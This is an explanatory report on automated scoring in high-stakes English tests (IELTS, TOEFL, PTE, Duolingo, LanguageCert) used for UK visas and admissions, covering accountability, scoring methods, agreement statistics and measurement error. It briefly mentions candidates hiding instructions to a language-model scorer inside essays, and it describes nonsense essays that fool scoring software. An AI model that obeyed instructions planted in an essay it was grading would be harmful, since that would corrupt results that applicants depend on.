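# Automatically scored tests in admissions, hiring and visa decisions: accuracy, oversight and accountability

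## What automatically scored tests decide, and who is involved

Automated scoring means that a computer marks test responses. The computer may compare each answer with a fixed key, or use a statistical or language model to estimate the mark a trained examiner would give. Many tests that help decide who may study, work or settle somewhere now use automated scoring for at least part of their marking. These tests are called high-stakes because their results have serious consequences for the people who take them.

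Language tests are a familiar example, used today by universities, professional bodies and governments. Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Test-takers have a say*, trace them back to 1941, when a Michigan body began testing the English of foreign students. The test provider is the organisation that designs a test and issues its scores. The score user is the university, employer or government office that bases a decision on a score. It often sets a cut score, the lowest score it will accept. For languages, score users commonly express the cut score as a level on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 for people who use the language with almost complete ease.

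In the UK, a secure English language test (SELT) is one the government has approved as proof of English for visas and citizenship. There are five approved providers, according to UK Visas and Immigration's *Prove your English language abilities with a secure English language test (SELT)* (2020, last updated June 2026). Applicants must take an approved version at an approved location, and their result must be no more than two years old when they apply.

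### Scoring a response and deciding about a person

A machine that scores a response does a different job from a machine or rule that decides about the person, but people often confuse the two. For the UK's Skilled Worker visa, a new applicant who relies on a test must show B2 in reading, writing, speaking and listening, according to *Knowledge of English*, the government's page for applicants. Someone who already held the visa before 8 January 2026 needs only B1 to extend it. Two people with identical B1 results from the same scoring system can get opposite decisions because the government changed the cut score.

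In a case before the Upper Tribunal (2025), a visa officer had refused an applicant because he lacked a valid reference number from an approved English test. The quality of the marking played no part. The applicant had taken IELTS, the International English Language Testing System, in June 2023, and the government's lawyer did not dispute that he had taken an English test. But his certificate named the ordinary "General Training" version and lacked the number that the visa version carries, so the officer could not find his result on the official checking portal. An administrative review upheld the refusal six months later, and the judge dismissed his challenge in January 2025.

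### One score and four parties

Suppose an engineer abroad has a job offer in the UK and books IELTS for UKVI, the version that counts as a Secure English Language Test (SELT). She takes the listening and reading parts on a screen, and a computer checks her answers against a key that subject experts set in advance. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that IELTS used human examiners for speaking and writing.

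The engineer sees very little of this. She gets a band from 0 to 9 for each skill and another for the whole test, but no list of the answers the computer marked wrong. She can pay for a re-mark, which cost $120 in the United States in 2023, retake the test, or take a different approved test.

The provider has access to far more: her responses, the answer key, the marking software and the records of how that software has behaved. In practice, only the provider can change her score or find out why a particular answer earned no marks.

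The score user is an officer of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office's *Assessing the English Language requirement* (2025) tells officers to look up the reference number from the application form on the provider's portal. They then check that the test was approved on the day the applicant took it and that every component reaches the required level. An applicant who falls short on one component does not meet the requirement. The published instructions on SELTs include no step for looking at an answer or asking how the computer marked it, and the officer cannot alter the score. The government, however, can move the cut score, change the list of approved tests, or accept other proof, such as a degree taught in English.

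The fourth party is the regulator, in this case Ofqual, which oversees qualifications in England. It can investigate and fine the provider, but it does not grant or refuse visas. In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English, one of the organisations behind IELTS, £875,000 for a fault in automatic marking that the company had found and reported itself. Ofqual counted 1,108 affected people who had taken the SELT version, but this figure does not show how many of them used the result in a visa application.

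This division of labour creates the accountability problem, because the provider says it only reports scores and the score user says it only relies on them.

In November 2025 a member of parliament asked the Home Office about forged IELTS results. The minister Mike Tapp replied (Parallel Parliament, *English Language*, 2025) that his department has no responsibility for the wider IELTS network and no oversight of it, because that network is separate from the Secure English Language Test (SELT) contracts. For SELTs, he said, officials check every result an applicant submits, and all test centres must undergo audits, some of them unannounced. The checks he listed concern identity, fraud and malpractice, so a genuine certificate with a wrong mark on it would pass all of them. However, the question was about forgery, so his answer does not prove that nobody at the Home Office looks at marking.

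Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos (2025), in *Ethical AI for language assessment*, argue that organisations should name and document in advance the responsibilities of everyone involved in an AI testing system, including who must put things right, and that people should be able to request human review of automated decisions about them. Both work at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, an IELTS partner. Their principles leave open who should pay when a wrong score has already led to a visa refusal. In IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026), a spokesperson took responsibility for the marking error and said that IELTS had offered refunds or resits to everyone affected. A refund does not reopen a refused visa application. Nineteen people had made contact about opportunities they might have missed.

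### What a wrong score costs

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the score user applies it. Visa decisions usually use a fixed minimum. The officer does not let a strong speaking result make up for a weak writing one, and an excellent reference from the employer does not affect the language requirement.

Universities have more discretion. A UK university with a record of compliance with the visa rules may assess an applicant's English itself, as long as it confirms to the Home Office that the applicant has reached level B2 and states the method it used. For a "gifted" student, the academic registrar can personally waive the requirement. Times Higher Education's *‘Worrying’ number of unverified English tests accepted in UK* (2026) describes a Home Office survey in which the vast majority of institutions accepted secure tests, while 35 per cent also used their own tests and 13 per cent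 accepted letters from recognised employers. A low test score need not rule out an applicant if the university has other evidence to weigh. However, many Australian universities require a minimum score from non-native English speakers, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Employers often have more candidates than jobs. They may use a test to reject everyone below a minimum score, or to rank the candidates and interview from the top. In a ranking, whether a score earns an interview depends on who else applied.

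| Use of the score | If the score is wrongly low | If the score is wrongly high |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum for a visa | The applicant faces a refusal, or pays for a resit and waits. A family or an employer may wait too. | The state admits someone below the level it requires. The visa holder may struggle, and may face questions if the provider later lowers the score. |
| Minimum weighed with other evidence for a university place | The applicant loses an offer or pays for a language course first. The university may lose a capable student and the fees. | The student pays for a course that is too hard to follow. Teachers and classmates carry some of the burden. |
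| Filter or ranking for a job | The applicant misses an interview, perhaps without learning why. The employer misses a good candidate. | The employer may hire the wrong person. A better candidate loses the place. |

In every row, the applicant is the first to be harmed by a score that is too low, and so has a strong reason to query it. Hardly anybody has a reason to query a score that is too high, so complaints are a poor way to find those errors. When candidates are ranked, an inflated score also harms others by pushing them down the list. Under a fixed minimum score for a visa, an inflated score lowers other applicants' chances only if the number of visas is limited.

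Patients may also be harmed if an assessment overstates a health worker's English. Doctors, dentists, nurses and midwives can meet the visa's English requirement with the assessment that their professional body accepts for registration, and the Home Office tells its officers that they don't need to check it further.

Applicants also pay to reach the required level. On 24 November 2026, the Home Office told a member of parliament who had asked about the cost of reaching B2 that people applying for settlement must take responsibility for meeting the higher English requirement (UK Parliament's *Immigration*, 2026). It will not provide additional funding for English classes for this purpose, but it is considering extra support for refugees. A resit after a marking error adds to what an applicant has already paid for lessons and a test.

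### The scale of use

According to Ofqual, people took 7.7 million IELTS tests between August 2023 and September 2025. Automatic marking is likely to be used for a growing share of IELTS tests. The PIE News' *IELTS to end paper-based exams amid shift in test formats* (2026) reported that paper-based IELTS would end in mid-2026, with a handwriting option for the writing component only.

The network of test centres for UK visas has 268 sites in 142 countries, according to a 2025 Home Office notice. The number of visa decisions that rest on these tests is harder to establish. In an answer about the Student visa, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office said it does not routinely publish how many applicants prove their English with a Secure English Language Test (SELT).

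The government wants to move to a single test that people can take remotely. In its tender notice, the Home Office (2025) described a service "underpinned by automation", estimated the contract at £816 million including VAT over up to eight years, and told bidders it could not forecast how many people would take the test. The partners behind IELTS withdrew from the bidding, arguing that fully remote tests have trouble meeting the standards visa decisions need. The Home Office was still choosing a supplier on 25 November 2026, according to *What is the HOELT?* (2026), a guide from the test-preparation company PrepEx.

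### From punched cards to language models

Marking by answer key suits questions with a short list of acceptable answers. Essays are harder to mark automatically. Project Essay Grade, the first serious attempt to grade them by computer, began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Ellis Page described the method in 1967 in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by American school pupils. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each one, such as its length, number of commas and average word length. Multiple regression, a standard statistical procedure, then weighted those features to best predict the teachers' judgments.

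Page used "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a teacher cares about, such as apt choice of words, and "prox" for something a computer could count that tended to go along with it, such as the share of uncommon words. The weighted proxes correlated at .71 with the teachers' judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a stricter trial, the team worked out the weights on half of the essays and applied them to the other half. Correlations between pairs of judges, four of them teachers and one the computer, ran from .44 to .61, and Page considered the five indistinguishable for practical purposes. This result reflects how loosely the teachers agreed with each other as much as it reflects the program's performance. The program largely ignored word order, and the feature most closely related to the grades was variation in word length.

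Commercial use took another three decades. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) dates the Intelligent Essay Assessor, built for undergraduate essays, to 1997, and the first commercial use of e-rater to February 1999. E-rater came from the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation that also runs the TOEFL English test. Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005) wrote in *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* that the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, adopted e-rater the same year and became the first large-scale test with automated essay scoring. They added that the technology was widely accepted as a complement to expert human raters, but not as a replacement.

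According to Zhang and colleagues, TOEFL still combined human raters with software in 2023, while the Pearson Test of English (PTE) and the Duolingo English Test left the marking to AI. Versions of PTE are on the UK's approved list, and Pearson's *UK Visa English Tests (SELT)* advertises results typically within two days. LanguageCert, another SELT provider, has published a study comparing its automated writing scores with those of trained human markers.

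The software also changed. E-rater worked from features its designers had chosen, such as grammar and organisation. By 2016 researchers had neural networks that learned to predict scores from the text itself, and *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that one of them beat feature-based systems by 5.6 per cent on a standard set of student essays. The newest approach uses a general-purpose language model instead of a purpose-built scorer. A teacher or test developer gives the model the task and relevant context in ordinary language, without needing expertise in machine learning, so the mark depends partly on how they word the instructions.

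## How a machine turns answers, essays and speech into a score

A certificate can depend on both multiple-choice answers and recorded speech, which computers score in very different ways. Current tests use an answer key, a formula fitted to human marks, or speech recognition followed by such a formula. In a newer method, a language model scores responses using a marking guide. In every case, the computer measures something fairly simple and the test provider infers an ability from it, which is where many scoring failures arise.

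### Matching answers to a key

In the reading and listening sections of the TOEFL, an answer that matches the key earns 1 point and any other answer earns 0 (Manna and colleagues, 2025, *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*). Some tests give partial credit. On one type of question in PTE Academic, candidates must tick every correct option. They gain a point for each correct tick and lose a point for each wrong one, but the total cannot fall below zero (Pearson, *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*).

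Adding up the points is not enough when candidates answer different questions. Everyone who takes the TOEFL reading section gets 20 scored questions of moderate difficulty, and the program then picks an easier or a harder set of 15. The Duolingo English Test adjusts the difficulty as it goes along, often after a single question. Both use item response theory, which relates the chance of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A common version is:

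P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The provider works out a and b from earlier candidates' answers. The program then estimates the θ that fits the new candidate's pattern of right and wrong answers, so two people with the same number correct can get different scores.

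An answer key directly measures only whether an answer matches. Anything else about a candidate's ability has to be inferred, and the inference is sometimes a big leap. In Duolingo's "Read and Select" task, for example, candidates have five seconds to decide whether a word is real or invented, and the result counts towards their reading score.

An answer key that is wrong or leaves out an acceptable answer is a more serious weakness than lucky guesses, because the program makes the same mistake for everyone who gives that answer, and no single result looks odd. The IELTS fault for which Ofqual fined Cambridge English involved no machine learning.

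### Scoring an essay from measured features

No key can list every good essay. The usual solution is still Page's, a weighted sum of measured features:

ŝ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x values are the measured features, the b values are the weights, and ŝ is the predicted mark. Using essays that humans have already marked, the developer chooses the weights that make the sum of (h − ŝ)² as small as possible, where h is the human mark.

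Suppose a program marks essays on a 6-point scale using three features, with these invented weights:

ŝ = 1.0 + 0.8 × (hundreds of words) + 0.1 × (percentage of uncommon words) − 0.3 × (errors per hundred words)

An essay of 200 words with 9 per cent uncommon words and 3 errors per 100 words gets 1.0 + 1.6 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 2.6. If the writer adds 100 words with the same mix of vocabulary and errors, the mark rises to 3.4, whether or not they improve the argument.

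Today's programs measure much more than this. For the TOEFL's email task, Manna and colleagues list the number of sentences and the similarity to the question among the features for content, and hedging words and modal verbs as indicators of politeness. Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) gives the share of advanced words as an example for vocabulary. For relevance, Duolingo's program converts the question and the answer into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

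cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

A value near 1 means the question and answer are close in content. An answer can score well and still be false or fail to answer the question.

PTE Academic uses the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which estimates how similar words and passages are in meaning by analysing large bodies of text. LanguageCert has combined countable features, such as sentence length, with embeddings from a language model called BERT. Its program adds up the results of many small decision trees, which can capture more complicated patterns than one fixed weight per feature.

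These programs measure counts, patterns and similarities directly, and use these to estimate relevance, organisation and quality of argument. In LanguageCert's trial, the automarker's marks matched human marks least closely on organisation and coherence. Its marks also covered a narrower range. On the first task, marked out of 32, the human marks ran from 1 to 32 and the machine's from 4 to 28, so a writer who got full marks from the humans lost at least four points with the machine.

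Candidates can also tailor their writing to the scoring formula. Ren and Blackhurst (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, argue that a longer, loosely related email with stock linking phrases could score higher on the TOEFL's content features without doing what the task asks. IELTS, a competitor, published their report, and the features that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) lists are only examples. The weakness is still real, and fitting a formula to human marks does not fully protect against it, because the formula can copy human graders' habits. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, studied a well-known collection of marked essays and found that human graders tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes.

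### Nonsense essays

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that scoring software can give high marks to nonsense. His BABEL Generator takes three keywords and writes a full essay in sentences that are grammatical but make almost no sense. One essay on privacy included "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reported that a commercial writing tutor, MY Access!, gave the essay 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for focus and meaning. According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, the tutor used the same scoring technology as the GMAT.

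Perelman also ran BABEL essays through ETS's e-rater, and his page *BABEL Generator* gives scores for 38 of them. E-rater had some defences, giving one essay a zero as off topic and warning that the same essay was too long to score accurately.

ETS researchers then built a detector for BABEL essays, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. A patent issued to Cahill and colleagues in December 2023 describes how to develop such a detector from a mixture of nonsense essays and essays written in good faith. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because BABEL was a research tool and students could not use it to write their essays. He had built it to show that students could add the features that scoring programs reward to any essay, however incoherent.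 His argument is the stronger one on this point, because a detector trained on one generator's output does not stop the programs from rewarding those features.

Providers now also try to catch bad answers before they earn marks. PTE Academic gives zero for content to an essay that is off topic or relies so heavily on memorised material that it does not properly answer the question. That essay then gets no marks for grammar or vocabulary. LanguageCert's program sets aside texts with fewer than 85 different words, very few valid English words or unusually heavy repetition. Duolingo gives very low scores to answers that are off topic or repetitive.

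Essays that mix memorised and original writing are harder to classify. A candidate may open with a memorised template and continue in their own words, and even experts struggle to label such essays consistently.

### Scoring speech

A speech recogniser first turns the recording into text and works out when each word was spoken. The program measures grammar and vocabulary from the transcript, and fluency and pronunciation from the audio. It then combines the measurements into a score using patterns learned from human marks, as it does for essays.

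Fluency is easier to measure. Manna and colleagues list speaking rate, pauses, hesitations and the length of the stretches between pauses. One of Duolingo's measures of pronunciation is the speech recogniser's confidence score for its transcription, which assumes that listeners can understand speech that a machine transcribes with high confidence.

When the task is to repeat a sentence, the program can compare the transcript with the original. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* sets the content score at 3 points for every word in the right order, 2 for at least half of them, 1 for fewer than half and 0 for almost nothing. Pronunciation and fluency earn separate points.

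The program measures timings and sound patterns directly, and it infers whether a listener would follow the speaker. An error by the recogniser affects everything that depends on the transcript. If a candidate says "ship" and the recogniser writes "sheep", the candidate may lose vocabulary marks for a correct sentence. Background noise and accents that were rare in the training data can cause such errors. When a recording is too quiet or unclear for the machine, Pearson sends it to a human.

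A fluent speaker may also fail to answer the question. TOEFL's marking guide for its interview task requires a relevant, developed answer, but Ren and Blackhurst point out that ETS does not explicitly list relevance among the scoring engine's features. Because the interviewer is a recording, the task also gives candidates little chance to show that they can take turns or clear up a misunderstanding.

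### Scoring with a language model and a marking guide

To score answers with a general-purpose language model, the developer gives it the task, the marking guide and the candidate's answer, often with sample answers and their marks. The model produces a mark for each criterion and, if prompted, a reason. The developer can then compare the model's marks with those of human markers and revise the instructions.

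This method needs no list of features, and the model can respond to the content of an argument, which a word count cannot do. But it gives an examiner no separate measurement to check. The model calculates which words are likely to follow the instructions and the essay, and the provider treats the resulting mark as a judgement of quality. The model's written reason for the mark may sound sensible without describing how the mark came about.

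In early tests of language models as essay scorers, Kundu and Barbosa found that ChatGPT and Llama generally gave lower marks than human raters did, and that their marks did not correlate well with the human ones. Those models are now old, and LanguageCert cites other studies in which language models matched or beat earlier scoring systems, particularly when researchers gave them an explicit guide and examples.

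LanguageCert still decided against a generative model for its automarker. It wanted features it could relate to its marking criteria, a system that needed less data, and predictable behaviour without drift or invented content. With drift, the same essay could get a different mark after a model update. Candidates may also try to hide instructions to the model in their essays. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes renewed concern that scoring systems based on language models may not measure the intended skill, and that they can be fooled, as earlier systems could.

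Of the five tests compared below, Duolingo's comes closest to this method. Each question in its Interactive Speaking task has its own guide with key content points, and the program checks how many of them the candidate covers. Duolingo describes this as a combination of AI and structured rubrics, but the AI may not be a general-purpose language model. The program scores answers during the test because it uses each one to choose the next question.

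### Combining human and machine marks

A human examiner reads the 200-word essay that the invented formula marked at 2.6, finds it short but well argued, and gives it 4. The candidate's result now depends on how the provider combines the two marks.

If the machine marks alone, the candidate gets 2.6 and no human assesses the essay. Spot checks help the provider see how the program performs overall, but they change little for this candidate unless the essay is in the sample. Most candidates receive their marks without a human having read their work.

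Averaging the two marks gives (4 + 2.6) / 2 = 3.3. Averaging is reasonable if both markers make small, unrelated errors, but here an inaccurate machine mark pulls the score below an accurate human one.

Under the fourth rule, a second human examiner marks the essay if the gap is more than 1.0. Here the gap is 1.4, so another examiner reads the essay without seeing the earlier marks and also gives it 4. The provider discards the machine's mark and reports the average of the two human marks, 4.0. If the cut score is 4, the candidate passes under this rule but would fail under averaging.

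With this trigger, a smaller machine error can leave the candidate worse off. If the machine had given 3.1, which is closer to the human mark, the gap would be only 0.9. Nobody would read the essay again, and a provider that averages marks within the limit would report 3.55. Any fixed limit creates cases like this, and the provider has to decide how many extra readings it will pay for to reduce them. LanguageCert, which uses two human markers, sends about 10 per cent of scripts to a Chief Examiner because the marks are too far apart.

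This rule also requires a human to read every answer. A cheaper version sends an answer to a human only when the program's confidence in its score is low. That works for a faint recording, but it can miss an essay that the program scores wrongly with high confidence.

### What the main English tests do

| Test | Reading and listening | Writing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTE Academic | Mostly automatic marking against set answers | AI marks everything; humans also review content on the three longer tasks | AI marks everything; humans also review content on four tasks |
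| Duolingo English Test | Automatic marking, with full or partial credit | AI alone | AI alone |
| TOEFL iBT | Automatic marking against a key | Key for building sentences; AI for the email and discussion tasks, with some human marking | AI, with some human marking |
| IELTS | Automatic marking against a key when taken on screen | Human examiners, as of 2023 | Human examiner in a live interview |
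| LanguageCert Academic | – | Two human markers, averaged; a Chief Examiner reviews large gaps | – |

LanguageCert's December 2025 validation report covers only writing. The company was still testing its automarker and planned two more phases of research, on agreement with several independent human markers and on fairness.

PTE Academic left the marking to AI in 2023 but has since added human review. Under Pearson's current guide, a human also reviews the content of answers to seven types of question, and a second human decides if the first disagrees with the machine. On the essay, a human also reviews the structure and the range of language. By Pearson's weightings, the tasks with human review make up about three quarters of both the writing and the speaking score. Even on those tasks, the machine alone marks pronunciation and fluency.

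Two humans marked each TOEFL speaking response until August 2019, when ETS replaced one of them with its SpeechRater program, according to the blog TOEFL Resources. In the version of the test launched in January 2026, the AI engine does much more of the scoring.

It is unclear how much of the TOEFL iBT's speaking and writing humans score. Manna and colleagues write that humans score responses when the engine lacks confidence, and regularly review a random sample. They also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* states that the AI engine will score speaking and writing, and calls human rating a critical component. TOEFL Resources reports that its writer asked at an ETS event and came away with the impression that not every response would go to a human rater. That is weak evidence, but it fits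 Manna and colleagues' statement about low-confidence responses. A university that requires a human to have marked every essay should ask ETS.

Duolingo is clearer, stating in its *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) that AI scores all answers. People still have a large part in the test. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) explains that they review the questions, label the answers used to train the scoring programs, and check for cheating. Duolingo calls this "human-in-the-loop" AI, a phrase that could easily mislead a score user, since none of those jobs involves marking a candidate's live answers. Universities receive a writing sample and a speaking sample, which an admissions officer can judge independently.

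In the IELTS speaking test, as Ren and Blackhurst describe it, an examiner interviews the candidate and gives separate bands for fluency and coherence, vocabulary, grammar, and pronunciation. The speaking band is the average of the four.

### Full automation or a hybrid

Duolingo justifies full automation largely by its consistency, since a candidate's score does not depend on how tired or harsh an examiner is. Candidates can take the test at any hour, finish in about an hour and get results within two days. The test is also cheap. Zhang and colleagues recorded a US price of $59 in 2023, against $255 for IELTS.

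Pearson's *Explaining computerized English testing in plain English* (2020), published before the company introduced its current human reviews, makes a related argument. It compares a scoring program to "an idealized human marker", because the program learns from many people's marks and loses much of their individual bias and unreliability. This is a good argument about quirks that differ between examiners, but it fails for habits they share, such as rewarding length, because averaging doesn't remove those.

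A program can agree with human raters without measuring the qualities they judge. Page's program agreed with his teachers about as closely as they agreed with one another, yet it counted commas and measured word lengths. Duolingo's technical manual reports a similar level of agreement between its programs and human raters, but this doesn't justify its conclusion that the programs measure the same qualities and give them the same weight as the raters do.

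The IELTS partners want to combine automated and human marking. They accept that automarkers are efficient and handle speech rate, long pauses, reading aloud and short set answers well. Their concerns are how automarkers judge implied meaning, argument and conversation, training data that leaves out some groups, and the risk that candidates learn to trick the system. They want humans to mark any response for which the automarker's confidence falls below a threshold. They also cite Ofqual guidance that AI cannot be the only means of determining results in high-stakes qualifications.

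Both sides are defending the tests they sell. The IELTS partners' threshold also depends on the program detecting when its score is likely to be wrong, which is doubtful for answers designed to fool it.

Automation can also limit what a test measures, and no rule for combining marks can fix that. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that Duolingo's commitment to generating and scoring questions automatically limits how fully its test can represent academic English. ETS published that report, which favoured TOEFL partly because its candidates had to combine information from several texts when they spoke and wrote. In January 2026 ETS removed the writing task that required this.

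Pearson's arrangement is a sensible compromise for content, where a program has to infer the most and human readers can therefore help most. It is less convincing for pronunciation, because the mark depends on how well the machine processes a particular person's speech, and the people who routinely review the content of spoken answers do not mark pronunciation.

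## Checking that scores are accurate enough for a cut score

When a decision depends on a cut score, a small marking error can lead to a refusal, whether people or software mark the test. The first check on a scoring system is agreement, which is how closely its marks match those of human markers. The second is reliability, which is how consistent a person's score would be if they took the test again. The third is validity, which is whether the evidence supports using the score for this particular decision. Software can agree closely with human markers even when the test turns away many qualified applicants.

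### Agreement with human markers

Exact agreement is the percentage of responses to which the machine and the human give the same mark. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) measured it on 12,100 essays from TOEFL tests taken in 2006 and 2007. The study used a version of Google's Gemma 3 language model trained on 480 other marked essays. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model's band matched the human band for 77.8 per cent of the essays and was within one band for 99.98 per cent.

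Both figures make the model look more accurate than it is, because the raters put 54 per cent of the essays in the medium band. A program that labelled every essay "medium" would agree exactly with the raters on 54 per cent of them and be within one band on the rest.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual way to correct for this:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

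O is the number of essays that got mark i from the human and mark j from the machine. E is the number expected if the machine assigned the same set of marks at random, and N is the number of possible marks. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks, so a two-mark gap counts four times as much as a one-mark gap. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Gayed's results show how this works:

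| Human raters' band | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1,330 essays) | 766 | 562 | 2 |
| Medium (6,568 essays) | 268 | 5,579 | 721 |
| High (4,202 essays) | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 |

The model missed by one band 2,685 times and by two bands twice. One-band errors have a weight of ¼ and two-band errors a weight of 1, so the weighted total is 673. Random marking would produce about 2,262, so the QWK is 1 − 673/2,262, or 0.70. The program that calls everything "medium" has a QWK of 0.

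*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* follows the convention that values above 0.70 show substantial agreement and values above 0.80 show strong agreement. The model just reaches the 0.70 threshold.

If a university accepts only essays in the medium band or above, the model wrongly passes 564 of the 1,330 essays that the raters judged low, or 42 per cent. Low essays are rare, so the model still makes the right pass-or-fail decision on 93 per cent of all essays, and a provider could truthfully advertise that figure. If the university accepts only the high band, the QWK is still 0.70, but the model wrongly fails 27 per cent of the high essays and wrongly passes 9 per cent of the rest.

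Some of these errors are only half a point on the model's finer scale, and the human raters will have made mistakes too. But missing the cut score by half a point leads to the same refusal as missing it by three.

QWK also depends on the marking scale and the spread of scores (*Beyond Holistic Scores*, 2026). A value from candidates of very mixed ability is therefore weak evidence of scoring accuracy among applicants who cluster around a cut score, where marking is hardest.

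### What accuracy studies have found

LanguageCert tested its own automarker on 2,394 people who had taken its academic writing test, each of whom wrote two pieces. It compared the machine's total marks, out of 32, with the final human marks. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two markers order the candidates, was 0.87 on both tasks. The average marks were close, at 18.1 from humans and 17.7 from the machine on the first task.

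These are good results, but correlation only measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. A machine that marked everyone five points too low would still correlate perfectly with the human marks. If the ordinary correlation is also about 0.87, the spread of the marks implies that machine and human marks typically differ by about 3 points out of 32, which matters a great deal to someone near a cut score. The study does not report how often the two marks put a candidate on the same side of a CEFR boundary.

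LanguageCert also found that only about 1.5 per cent of scripts had a gap between machine and human marks large enough to trigger a Chief Examiner's review, compared with about 10 per cent when two humans mark. LanguageCert acknowledges that this comparison favours the machine, because the machine's marks were compared with final marks, which average two markers and include the Chief Examiner's corrections. The 10 per cent comes from comparing two individual markers before any correction. LanguageCert does not say in the report whether any of the scripts in the study had also been used to train the machine, so score users should ask.

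Results for general-purpose language models vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, a review from Georgia State University, collected 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, many of them below 0.70. Some studies reported only their best result, so these values may overstate how closely the models agree with human raters.

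In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best instructions for each model and tested the models on the rest. The highest agreement with human marks (QWK) was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

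All three models pulled marks towards the middle. Where human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed on average by only 2.5 to 3. The averaged machine mark was about 12 points too low for first-class work (70 and above) and about 12 points too high for work that humans had marked below 50. A cut score of 70 would therefore reject many of the students it should select. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks did not make any of them more accurate. Stretching the marks back out restored their spread but increased the average error.

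Using a second model as a check would not have helped much either. The three models all erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. When a provider offers agreement between two language models as proof of accuracy, the models may agree only because they make the same mistakes.

The most favourable recent result comes from a company, Medly AI. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to the company's own mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in most of the UK take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. In English, the two examiners agreed at a QWK of 0.65, while the best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with them at 0.75 on average. In maths, the figures were 0.84 for the examiners and 0.86 for the best model. The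 English result is based on only eight questions.

A machine can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other and still fall short of perfect marking. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each human mark as a true score plus a random error. When two examiners disagree, both of their errors contribute, but when a very consistent machine disagrees with an examiner, nearly all the error is the examiner's. On this reasoning, if two examiners agree at 0.65, a perfect marker would agree with either of them at about √0.65, or 0.81. GPT-5.5's 0.75 is therefore better than a typical second examiner but short of perfect. A universal pass mark of 0.70 is a poor choice because the two human examiners would have failed it.

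Uto warns that the calculation assumes examiners' errors are unrelated. If examiners share a bias, the highest agreement a perfect marker could reach may be lower than the calculation suggests.

The favourable and unfavourable results may both be right. Medly's questions came with detailed mark schemes, and many were worth only a few marks, while the psychology assignments were long pieces that universities marked out of 100 by their own criteria. Newer models have also overtaken those used in both studies. So neither result establishes how well a machine will mark a different test, and a score user should ask for evidence from the test it plans to accept, marked by the scoring system now in use.

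### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Even with perfect marking, a score would depend partly on chance. A candidate might get a familiar essay topic in March and an unfamiliar one in April, or sleep badly before the test. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than error.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts reliability into points on the score scale:

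SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely candidates' scores spread around the average. Providers can't test one person hundreds of times, so they estimate an average error for a whole population. The error for a particular person, or at a particular level, may be larger.

If a test section has a standard deviation of 1.0 band and a seemingly high reliability of 0.90, its standard error of measurement (SEM) is 1.0 × √0.10, or 0.32 of a band. An applicant whose true level is 7.25 and who needs a score of 7.0 will fail if random error lowers her score by more than 0.25, which is 0.79 of an SEM. If errors are normally distributed, that happens about 21 per cent of the time.

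Many score users set a minimum for each of reading, writing, listening and speaking. If the applicant's true level is 7.25 in all four, her chance of passing each section is about 0.785, and her chance of passing all four is 0.785⁴, or 0.38. About 62 per cent of such applicants miss at least one minimum, even though their true level is high enough in all four skills.

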